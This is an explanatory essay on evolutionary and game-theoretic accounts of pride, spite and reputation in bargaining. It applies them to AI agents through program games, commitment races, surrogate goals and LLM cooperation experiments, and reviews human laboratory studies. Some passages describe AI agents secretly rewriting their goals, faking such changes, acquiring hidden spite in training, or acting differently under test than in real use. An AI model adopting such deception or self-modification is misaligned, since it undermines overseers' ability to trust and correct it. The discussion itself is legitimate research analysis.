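If a temper wins better bargains, people who have one may prosper and leave more descendants. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) adds this possibility to a standard bargaining model. The actors can value conflict more or less than its material results justify, and those who gain more resources reproduce more. In the models, "irrational" toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict, and the biases that evolve inevitably lead to some fighting.

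Fearon's $100 example illustrates the trade-off. Two ordinary parties that split the difference take $50 each. Suppose one party is so keen to fight that it doesn't mind the $20 it would lose in a war. War then feels worth $50 to it, so it refuses anything less, while the other party would still let it have up to $70. Splitting the difference now gives it $60. Two parties with this attitude still settle at $50 each, so a party that has it does better against ordinary opponents and no worse against others like itself. But if both are a little keener and feel that a war would be worth $55, no division satisfies them, and each ends up with the $30 that a war is really worth.

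Spite can spread in a similar way. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, analyze a game that, with suitable numbers, describes two producers sharing a market. Each chooses how much to make, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both care only about their own earnings, each makes 4 and earns 16. Suppose one becomes mildly spiteful, so that every 3 its rival earns bothers it as much as losing 1 itself. It makes 4.8. The ordinary producer, knowing this, cuts back to 3.6, and the spiteful one earns about 17.3 against its rival's 13. If both are spiteful, each makes 4.5 and earns 13.5. That is still slightly more than an ordinary producer earns against a spiteful one, so spite takes over, even though everyone then earns less than the original 16.

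DiGiovanni and colleagues build on earlier work that gives a general formula for the stable degree of concern for the other player. It is *κ*/(2 − *κ*), where *κ* measures how much one player's effort helps or hurts the other. In the market *κ* is −1, which gives the spite of one third. If *κ* is 0.5, each player's effort helps the other, and the formula gives a generosity of one third. Visible feelings can therefore be useful without being hostile, and which ones spread depends on whether people's efforts help or hurt each other.

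These results depend on players knowing each other's preferences. If the ordinary producer could not tell that its rival was spiteful, it would keep producing 4, and the spiteful one would overproduce and earn about 15.6 instead of 16. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) concludes from the literature that evolution favors pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. In a small group, a player can get ahead by making a rival poorer. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) models a few players, such as neighboring countries, and finds that those with the preferences that survive reject some peaceful divisions that self-interested players would accept.

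The models also restrict what players can do. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if some players can commit to a fixed action whatever the rival is like, spite or generosity is no longer the only stable outcome. Earlier work they cite allows every possible preference, and wasteful preferences then cannot last, because newcomers can behave like everyone else toward the majority while cooperating among themselves.

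DiGiovanni and colleagues partly restore the original result by penalizing players for complexity. In a single game, a fixed habit is simpler than reasoning about the other side, and it wins, but having a separate habit for each of many games brings a large penalty. When the penalty was high enough, their simulated populations settled on players who reason about each situation with some spite or generosity built in. A feeling is then a simple rule that covers many cases. This seems a plausible account of people, who cannot learn a separate response to every quarrel, but software may face different limits on complexity.

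### Can the motives come apart?

The commitment argument is one reason Dafoe and colleagues think it "largely futile" to separate instrumental from intrinsic motives. They point out that building a reputation means giving up some later freedom to be believed now, and that the most effective threats are automatic. A person can therefore have good reason to have values or emotions that will later make them act against their interests.

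Dafoe and colleagues' extreme example is the United States answering a Soviet attack on Europe by starting a nuclear war. That decision would have been suicidal, and the people making it might well have been in a state of extreme emotion. Dafoe and colleagues argue that this would not show the policy was irrational beforehand, since being ready to carry it out could have deterred the attack. They treat Russia's mobilization in 1914 in a similar way. It ended terribly, but it is fair to judge a decision by what its makers knew at the time.

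In their account, honor is a particularly strong commitment because it ties several kinds of conduct together. In many cultures a person can lose honor through cowardice, dishonesty or disobedience, and others then think worse of them in every respect. Someone who backs down in one quarrel therefore also risks their reputation for honesty.

The argument that pride and honor are strategic tools is hard to refute for humans, which is a weakness, because almost any outburst can be explained as the downside of a useful disposition. The commitment account does make one testable prediction, that the feeling should be visible before the other side decides, because a secret grudge deters nobody unless people already expect such grudges.

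A designer might build two AI agents that differ only in pride, which nobody can do with people. Both would have the same item and the same fighting cost as before, but only one would have a visible temper. If ten uncertain rivals are watching, both agents have reason to fight. If there is one rival, no witness and no later dispute, only the agent with the temper keeps its item. The calm agent loses 1 in that case, but it also avoids losing 3 in fights with rivals whom no display would have stopped.

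So the question about motives has an answer for AI, though it may not have one for people. An agent without pride or honor still has the incentives that come from repeated disputes, but it loses the ability to make a believable threat in a one-off dispute. It might find another way to make such threats believable. Language models may not lack these feelings, since researchers have measured emotion-like states in them.

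### Doing honor's work by calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that human honor is an evolutionary shortcut in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, a reputation for keeping promises brings benefits in the distant future, and natural selection has trouble finding genes that make people keep their word only when those benefits are large enough. An instinctive dislike of cheating was easier to evolve. They expect a capable AI to get the useful effects of honor through calculation, without the feeling. They compare this to curiosity, since an AI can investigate surprising things without enjoying murder mysteries.

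Applied to threats, this suggests an agent that fights exactly when a reputation is worth the loss. But threats sometimes work only if others believe the agent will fight even when it is no longer worth the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer for agents that can read each other's minds. They and their colleagues studied programs that can see each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Any two copies of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

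That method fails when one side cannot read the other, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans could not rely on a promise from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Humans could not check its threats this way either. A person's flushed face is at least weak evidence that a threat is sincere, and a calculating machine would need a substitute for it.

Threats also differ from promises in a way that weakens the analogy. Both parties gain if a promise is believable, so both have reason to make inspection work, but the target of a threat may be better off not understanding it. The agent's code cannot deter a rival that refuses to look at it, and the agent must then either fight at a loss or show that its commitment was empty.

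Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honorable people. Their prediction that AIs would treat honor as a matter of calculation applies to much more capable systems.

### Agents that choose to become vengeful

A calm agent could also give itself the missing feeling, or something with the same effect. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It starts from AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an agent might add to its goals "a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly" and then show its opponents the change.

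In one argument for pride as a strategic tool, an agent threatens to punish Alice if she treats it badly. Alice ignores the threat because punishing her afterward would only waste the agent's resources. If the agent first changes its goals so that it would hate to leave a threat unfulfilled, and Alice can see the change, she does not mistreat it. The agent is then better off by its old goals, so it would agree to the change. It could resist blackmail in the same way, by making itself hate to give in.

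Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change. The agent must expect to do better by its current goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least some of its goals. An agent far stronger than everyone around it would have no reason to change. They argue that smarter agents in a crowded world would see the advantage of particular goals and adopt them. They present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

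By this route, a population of dispassionate agents with no interest in revenge could come to value it, perhaps before long. The structural explanation would account for why they changed, and the psychological one for how they behaved afterward.

The article itself contains most of the objections. An agent would do even better by only pretending to change, or by hiding a routine that later restores its old goals, so others have reason to doubt what they see. An agent that has broken its word can also regain trust by publicly rewriting itself again, so it has less to lose by cheating, and others will put less weight on its reputation. Where an ordinary reputation is enough, the agent may not need to change.

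It is also hard to choose what an agent should hate. An agent that can't bear to give in to threats has to tell blackmail from an ordinary sale, such as a barista refusing to hand over a coffee until it pays $3.95. And if two agents have to divide $100 and each has made itself unable to accept less than $80, neither gets anything. Miller and colleagues expect that a population might contain a mix of aggressive and passive agents, because aggression works well against passive agents but is ruinous against other aggressive ones.

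Clifton, who helped develop the complexity model, adds in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that more credible commitments could embolden actors to make threats more often, increasing the total damage. The argument for self-modification is strongest for a single agent that moves first among peers who can inspect it, and much weaker when those peers modify themselves too.

### Spite as a by-product of training

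Agents could also acquire hostile preferences that nobody chose. Clifton describes two extremes. A purely spiteful agent acts as if it aimed to minimize what another agent wants. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Milder versions also make bargaining harder. In Fearon's $100 example, an ordinary party would accept any share above $30, but one that minded each dollar its rival received as much as losing 50 cents itself would refuse any share below about $43.

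One possible source is training that selects the agents that do best relative to their opponents, which gives agents reason to give up some of their own score to lower someone else's. Suppose a developer in the two-producer market rewards each program only for its lead over the other. Each program then does best by making 6 whatever its rival does. Together they make 12, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. Another source is human behavior, since a system that learns what people want from how they act may copy quarrels those people would not endorse on reflection.

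Clifton considers the extreme cases "prima facie quite unlikely". Training an agent on relative scores doesn't guarantee spite in later use, since it might learn to compete in a game without caring about rivals elsewhere. The incentive to sabotage also shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because hurting one of a hundred others hardly improves an agent's position against their average. Clifton recommends that developers look for training set-ups that reward harm and remove them, although that is harder when the hostility comes from human data.

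Spite of this kind also may not work as a strategic tool. In the evolutionary models, hostile preferences help an agent because rivals see them and retreat. Training rewards whatever raises the score, even if nobody outside training can see the resulting preference. An agent could therefore leave training with a hidden taste for harming rivals. It would fight more than an agent without that taste but be no better at deterring rivals, at least until its behavior revealed the preference.

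## How disputes between software agents differ from disputes between people

In most models of reputation, rivals learn what an agent is like by watching whether it fights or gives way. People rarely have a better method, because they can't read each other's minds. Software agents might, since a program can take another program's code as input. Agents that could read each other's code, or sign contracts neither side could break, might have little use for a reputation for resolve.

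### Programs that read each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a model called a program game, in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves and each program reads the other's code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) applies his idea to a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 3 and its victim loses 1. With ordinary moves, a player always does better by betraying. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program is betrayed and gets 0 at best, so neither gains by switching.

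The same method could settle a dispute. In Fearon's example, where a war over $100 is worth $30 to each side, both could submit a program that accepts $50 if the other program is identical and fights otherwise. If one side submits a different program, the other side's program fights. This works in a single encounter with no observers, so it doesn't depend on reputation.

A stray space in one copy would break that arrangement. A more robust program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), works like FairBot but searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough, and no opponent can defect while DupocBot cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds spread. When the programs could identify each other exactly, every population ended in full cooperation.

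If rivals could see an agent's true payoffs in its code, they would no longer have the doubt that makes bluffing work. The code could also reveal a rule that the agent cannot change, such as defending every item whatever the loss. Rivals who dislike fights would then stay away from the start. In both cases, the agent would gain nothing by fighting to show how it will behave.

Software agents can inspect each other without exposing everything. Clifton describes agents that copy themselves and let the copies examine each other, so that each side learns only what it needs to strike a bargain. An agent might reveal its military strength on condition that the other side doesn't exploit the information. The two could then replace the war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. In Fearon's example, that is a coin toss for the $100, worth $50 to each side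 instead of the $30 it expects from war. The agents might also simulate the fight and accept the result, or jointly build a successor AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. If the hypothesis is right, fights over reputation may be a problem mainly for people and early AI systems.

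### Contracts compared with reputation

Agents that can't read each other's code might still make binding commitments through outside institutions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to existing commitment devices or designing new ones for them. Its examples include escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such arrangements using six language models told to maximize their own points. The models played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player has an incentive not to.

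- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. In one version they also saw the records of that partner's former partners.
- Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a third party with a published plan, for example to cooperate only if everyone had delegated.
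- Under contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did.

In the scores below, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after the models that earned more had become more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this result for reputation.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
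| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with former partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the gap comes from how well the models used them. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about what others intended or would do in 58% of their recorded reasoning. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In a later essay, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state how the incentives have changed, whereas a record has to be interpreted. Tewolde also warns that a different version of reputation, such as one with an agreed norm for judging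 past conduct, might do better.

The reputations in these experiments were for cooperating, and no model could start a fight to look tough. The models were also older than today's best, and the experimenters' software enforced every contract for free. The results suggest that agents in disputes might use cheap enforcement if they have it and neglect reputation. They don't show what agents would do where nobody can enforce a contract, which is where fights over reputation are most likely.

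### Why able agents might still fight

Clifton builds on Fearon's explanations for war to list the ways rational agents can end up in a conflict that leaves all of them worse off. The table adds the conflict-prone preferences that Clifton treats separately and leaves out a few causes that Clifton considers implausible.

| Cause | Example | Would inspection and binding agreements prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
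| Private information | Each side misjudges how willing the other is to fight | Yes, if the agents can prove what they disclose |
| No way to commit | One side attacks now because the other will soon be too strong to hold to a deal | Yes |
| A prize nobody can divide | The loser of a lottery for a holy site would rather fight than accept the result | Yes, if both can bind themselves to the result |
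| Incompatible commitments | Each side has locked in a demand, and together they exceed the prize | No |
| Conflict-prone preferences | One side would rather fight than accept a reasonable settlement | No |

Even where the table's answer is yes, the remedy may come too late. Clifton argues that early AGIs might be opaque to one another, and that designing more transparent successors could take time that a competitor would use to get ahead. AIs might also be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine one another's workings. At least until then, AI agents would know about as little of each other as people do, and would have the usual reasons to fight for reputation.

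Some limits on what agents can learn from each other's code might never go away. A complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. An agent that receives a copy of its rival also has to establish that the copy is genuine, and even genuine code may not control what the rival does. In a 2019 research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton imagines two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program controls the other's finger. Code can also mislead its readers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and some of the programs were cooperative while others were deceptive.

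Duclaux and colleagues measured how much transparency cooperation needs. In their simulations, each of the eight programs received only partial information about which program it faced, and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual betrayal if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but at 48% every simulated population cooperated fully. When programs required only 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, and when they required certainty, only full transparency worked. These thresholds come from simple programs and would surely differ for real agents, but the sudden jump suggests that small improvements in inspection may achieve nothing until they reach a threshold.

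They also prove that if every player can swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, reading code achieves nothing, because the possible stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. For example, an agent tested on sample situations can pass the test and then act differently in a real dispute if it can tell the two apart.

### Races to commit first

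An agent that can lock in a demand doesn't need to fight for a reputation, because rivals can see that it will not back down. But its rivals may be able to lock in demands too. *The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that look only at consequences as both "bullies" and "cowards", because they threaten others when that benefits them and give in to commitments that others have already made. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do, even if it has not thought the matter through.

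The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gave an example in April 2026 in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Each may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same.

Fearon's $100 example shows why locking in a demand is tempting. Suppose the parties split the money evenly if neither locks in a demand. If only one does, it gets $60 and the other accepts $40. If both do, they fight a war worth $30 to each. A party then does better by locking in if it thinks there is less than an even chance that its rival is doing the same. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each locks in half the time, war breaks out in a quarter of encounters, and each party averages $45, compared with $50 if neither could commit.

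One remedy is for each AI to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough, because a rival that knows about the withdrawal clause can exploit it by demanding more. Clifton suggests a milder version, in which agents whose commitments clash bargain again instead of carrying them out.

Agents with good intentions can still clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different standards of fair division. Suppose the two AIs, A and B, have $100 to divide, B has no use for more than $50, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution, a well-known standard, picks the division with the highest product of the two gains, which is $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A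 gets about $67 and B about $33. If A has committed to punish any offer below $67 and B any offer below $50, they fight, and each regards the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo thinks reputation discourages threats among people, since even a calculating child won't give lunch money to a bully if that invites more bullying. This effect might be weaker among AGIs. A threat could be so devastating that giving in looks best even if it invites more threats, and an AI might not expect to meet others who would exploit its weakness. On this view, better commitment devices could lead to fewer fights over reputation and more conflicts between agents that have made incompatible commitments.

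The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* took the opposite view, but its author soon reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. The proposed solution might still stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster.

People may also speed up the race by handing more decisions to AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a reason to do so: some commitments may be believable only if no human can intervene. Credible commitments also help extortionists. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment.

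### Many copies with one reputation

Other features of software could make reputation matter more than it does for people. An agent might deal with a hundred thousand counterparts, all able to consult a permanent record of its past disputes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses IDs for agents, which would help to build such a record, because without them an agent that had backed down could return under a new name. The rest of the argument is inferred from economists' models of firms.

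An agent with a hundred thousand counterparts would have far more to protect than a state with ten rivals, but under those models it might not have to fight many more disputes. Its first few disputes would be more dangerous, because more would depend on how they ended.

This effect could also apply to agents that have only one dispute each, if they are copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 copies each hold an item worth 1, each copy has one rival, and a copy that fights loses 3. A copy that considered only its own dispute would give up its item. But the other 999 rivals may then conclude that the rest of the copies will give way too. If just 0.3% of those rivals made demands as a result, the copies would lose about three more items, for a total loss of about 4. Fighting would lose them only 3, as long as it kept those rivals away.

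When copies of a model share a reputation, a copy has a reason to fight for it only if it cares what happens to the others. A copy that values only its own customer's results would give way and let the others suffer for it. The developer has a stake in all the copies and might train every one to stand firm. The model could then fight for reputation because a company had calculated that it should, even though no single copy had a reason to. Copies might also reason that they will probably decide alike because they run the same code, so each is in effect choosing for all of them.

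Copies also make a reputation easier to check. A rival who can rent the same model can run a thousand practice disputes and see what it does. Dilmé and Kolb's results imply that outside evidence this good would leave little room for bluffing, and that a real fight would add almost nothing to it. Bluffing would survive if the model behaved differently in practice disputes than in real ones, or if each customer gave its copy instructions that rivals couldn't see.

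Current models may also be poor judges of which agents resemble each other. Tewolde describes experiments in which models were more willing to cooperate when told that the other player was similar to them. Arbitrary similarity scores had nearly the same effect as meaningful ones, and the models tended to overestimate their similarity to other models. If agents judge reputations this loosely, a concession by one model could hurt agents that have little in common with it.

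### Refusing threats as a policy

An agent could instead adopt a fixed policy of never giving in to threats. It would refuse even in a final dispute that nobody else sees, where a reputation is worthless. Only the party considering a threat has to know about the policy, and once it knows, it has no reason to make a threat that will gain it nothing.

Some decision theorists think a well-designed agent would behave this way without any special device. An "updateless" agent follows the policy that would have been best to choose before it knew what situation it would face, so it doesn't reconsider when a threat arrives. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, which carries the same danger of committing too early.

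Like a visible temper, the policy is worthwhile only if it deters enough of the rivals that would otherwise have come. It won't deter a rival that can't or won't read it, or one that committed to its threat before reading it.

### Redirecting threats to something harmless

Surrogate goals are meant to give a threatener no reason to ignore them. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to mind Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it would mind the advertisements. Alice loses nothing by threatening to burn the money instead, because she is just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

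Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both at the same rate. Further training on examples worked best, a three-step procedure worked almost as well, and explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. In the three-step procedure, the model checks for a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and answers the translated version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

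The experiments used models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models would probably do better. At first, some of the models tested seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers told them not to. One pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

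The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the burned money, which is probably harder to achieve than getting the model to follow the rule. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation agenda, advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can read directly, so they would have to show them through their actions. An agent might then need a separate reputation for caring about its surrogate goal, which it could build only by giving in to threats that do its owner no harm.

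Bob also has an incentive to cheat. Once the threatened harm is fake, he would like his agent to refuse every time, but Alice would then go back to threatening his business. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that parties who expect conflict to be less damaging will demand more. Counterparts may therefore agree to such schemes only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and it is still unclear how to guarantee that.

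Surrogate goals might work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. A developer could also rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, with no exception for emergencies when no human can be reached.

A surrogate goal protects the target of a threat but doesn't change the threatener's concern for reputation. If Alice's other targets are watching, she still has a reason to burn the $100 when Bob's agent refuses, so that they will believe her next threat.

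## Laboratory experiments with human players

The historical record can't easily show how much the number of potential opponents matters, because countries that face many opponents also differ from other countries in wealth, history and geography. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, give the example of comparing China, facing four potential aggressors, with India, facing eight, where any difference in behavior could have other causes. In a laboratory, an experimenter can double the number of opponents or add a spectator and keep everything else the same. The players are the same kind of people each time, and they earn real money that depends on their choices.

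### Borrowers who want to look honest

One of the first careful tests, Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988), used loans instead of price wars. A borrower faced eight bankers in turn. Each banker decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan decided whether to repay it. Later bankers knew how earlier loans had turned out. Schmidt's *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994) lists the payoffs for one version, in a laboratory currency that players exchanged for dollars afterward.

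| Outcome | Banker | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Loan not repaid | −100 | 150 |

An ordinary borrower with only one loan does best to default. The experimenters gave a third of the borrowers payoffs that made repaying more profitable, and told the bankers so. An ordinary borrower could therefore pass for one of these honest borrowers, much as the ordinary incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's model passes for an obstinate one. If every banker lends until they see a default, repaying seven loans and defaulting on the eighth earns 570, while defaulting on the first earns 220.

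With these payoffs, the last banker should lend only if the chance of repayment is at least 79%. Kreps and Wilson's rule then implies that ordinary borrowers will always repay the first three loans and begin to default occasionally on the fourth. After many repetitions, people played roughly this way. Defaults became more common toward the end of each game, as predicted, but borrowers repaid later in the game and more often than the rule implies.

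Camerer and Weigelt suggested that the bankers came to the experiment already believing that some ordinary borrowers would behave honestly despite their payoffs. If bankers put that share at 17%, the first defaults should come on the fifth loan instead of the fourth. The best-fitting value of this "homemade" belief was close to 17% both when a third of the borrowers had honest payoffs and when a tenth did. It was about 17% again when none did, a case in which Selten's induction predicts no lending.

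The exact figure is doubtful because, as Schmidt points out, Camerer and Weigelt calculated it from a single period of play in each version. When he used all the data, the size of the belief varied between versions with no clear pattern. Some such belief does seem necessary, though. In the version without honest borrowers, Schmidt found that the standard theory described the players no better than a coin toss. Once he allowed for a homemade belief, he had to treat only 19% of the moves in the last third of the experiment as random.

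Reputation models depend on this doubt, and the players supplied it themselves, presumably because most people have met someone who repays debts on principle.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs, then lowered what ordinary borrowers earned by defaulting. In the theory, bankers late in the game lend just often enough to keep an ordinary borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. With the payoffs in the table, that is 64% of the time. If defaulting earned 100 instead of 150, it would be 44%, because a borrower with less to gain from defaulting needs less encouragement to repay. The theory therefore makes the odd prediction that bankers should lend less often when borrowers are less tempted to default, while borrowers should behave as before. The players contradicted both predictions, and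 a homemade belief of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could not explain the results.

People in these experiments clearly built reputations, but probably by a rougher method than the equilibrium calculation. The theory is therefore better at predicting whether people invest in a reputation than how much they invest.

### Defenders who want to look tough

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested fighting rather than loan repayment, using a chain-store game in which one monopolist faced a series of entrants over eight periods. Some monopolists were "strong", meaning they always earned more by fighting than by giving way, while "weak" ones lost by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, as Selten had said he would, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists for them to imitate.

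Tingley and Walter used the same payoffs but changed the number of entrants. A defender earned 300 points if an entrant stayed out. If the entrant came in, an ordinary defender earned 160 by giving way and 70 by fighting. A third of the defenders always did better by fighting. Entrants knew this proportion but not which type they faced, and they saw how the defender had treated earlier entrants. The experimenters called the two sides "first movers" and "second movers" to avoid suggesting conflict.

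An ordinary defender therefore lost 90 points by fighting and gained 140 for each later entrant scared off. A defender who gave way to all eight entrants would earn 1,280 points, while one who fought the first, scared off the next six and gave way to the last would earn 2,030. The theory predicts that defenders facing eight entrants will always fight the first three, while those facing four will fight only some of the time. It also predicts that in rounds where entrants sometimes come in, they will do so about 36% of the time, since a 64% chance of being left alone next time makes up for the 90 points lost by fighting.

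| Player | Prediction | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defender, only one dispute | Never fights | Fought in 8% of choices |
| Ordinary defender, first of four entrants | Fights sometimes | Usually gave way |
| Ordinary defender, first of eight entrants | Always fights | Gave way even more often |
| Ordinary defender, next-to-last entrant | Increasingly gives way | More than half of those who had not yet given way fought |
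| First of four entrants | Enters 36% of the time | Entered more than 80% of the time |
| First of eight entrants | Stays out | Entered about as often as the first of four |

The first row is the best evidence for the structural explanation. Ordinary defenders almost never fought in the one-dispute version, which had different players but the same payoffs. They fought much more when there were later entrants to impress. So the players had no general taste for fighting, and the prospect of further disputes was enough to make them fight.

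Doubling the number of later entrants had no such effect. Contrary to the prediction, defenders facing four entrants were 24 percentage points more likely to fight the first one than defenders facing eight. It looks as if players considered whether more entrants would follow but paid little attention to how many. In the questionnaire afterward, one player advised fighting "until the last move", a rule that is the same for four entrants as for eight.

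Many defenders fought too little at the start. Nearly half never tried to build a reputation, and several explained that they had picked the option that paid 160 every time. They had overlooked the entrants still to come. Practice helped somewhat. By the fourth repetition, defenders facing eight entrants fought the first one about half the time. One wrote that it "took a while to figure out".

The excess fighting near the end is harder to interpret. Part of it arose because the defenders who always gave way had already done so and dropped out of the comparison. Tingley and Walter add that fighting for too long did little damage, so players had less chance to notice the mistake. Risk-averse entrants could also make late fighting more worthwhile than the standard calculation assumes. Tingley and Walter also consider the possibility that some people enjoyed being known as strong, or at least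 disliked being known as weak.

Building a reputation for fighting was profitable in this setting. Entrants were more likely to challenge a defender they had seen give way, and defenders who fought in the first period earned less in that period but more afterward, whether they faced four entrants or eight. Jung and colleagues rejected several of the detailed predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model, and Tingley and Walter's results also conflict with several, but neither set of results gives much reason to doubt the basic incentive to build a reputation.

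In Tingley and Walter's experiment, defenders chose their response before they learned whether the entrant would come in. This could have affected the results, because Trockel's version of the game works the same way and makes deterrence easier to justify. In a follow-up with a single dispute, Tingley and Walter compared this procedure with ordinary turn-taking and found virtually no difference.

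### Looking foolish in front of an audience

Psychologists have instead removed the later disputes and given players a reason to feel humiliated. In a 1968 experiment by B. R. Brown, an accomplice of the experimenter systematically exploited the players. An audience then told some of them that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others, who had been exploited in the same way, that they had looked good. Johnson (1971) reports in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* that the humiliated players were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though retaliating reduced their earnings.

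Both groups had lost the same amount to the same opponent, so the difference came from what the audience said about them. This is close to a pure test of feeling, though a player might also care what real people think for practical reasons outside the experiment.

Johnson ran an experiment with 20 male students. Each raced an accomplice on a map to one of three goals, worth 3,000, 1,000 and 300 points, and earned money according to his points. After the student's first move toward the biggest prize, the accomplice sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went on. A student who defied the threat and won the race would end up with nothing if the accomplice carried it out, while one who switched to the second goal could earn 1,000 points.

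Johnson varied only who called out the moves and plotted them on the wall. When a man did this, nine of the ten students complied at once and the tenth complied later. When an attractive woman did it, two complied at once, four complied after first resisting, and four never did. The students the woman watched also rated the fine as less important to avoid, and they saw their opponent as more foolish and less greedy. Johnson thought they had stopped treating the threat as a move in a contest for money and had taken it as a personal attack.

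The woman would make no demands on the students, and the game ended as soon as they reached a goal, so a dispassionate agent would have ignored her. But twenty students is a very small sample, and the experiment assumes that her presence made them want to save face, rather than, for example, distracting them or making them more competitive in general.

Johnson advised delivering threats in private. Secrecy makes giving way easier for a calculating opponent too, so the success of private threats would not show which explanation is right.

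### Refusing free money

The ultimatum game, which Reed and DeScioli used to study angry faces, is the best-known case of people giving up money to punish someone when they have nothing to gain later. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would therefore accept any offer above zero. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003) reports that people in industrialized societies most often offer about half, whatever the sum, and that offers of around 20% are rejected about half the time.

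Sanfey and colleagues removed any reason to build a reputation inside the experiment. Nineteen people responded to offers to split $10 while lying in a brain scanner. They had met ten partners beforehand, and knew that they would play each one once and that no partner would learn how they had treated the others. In another ten rounds, the offers came from a computer.

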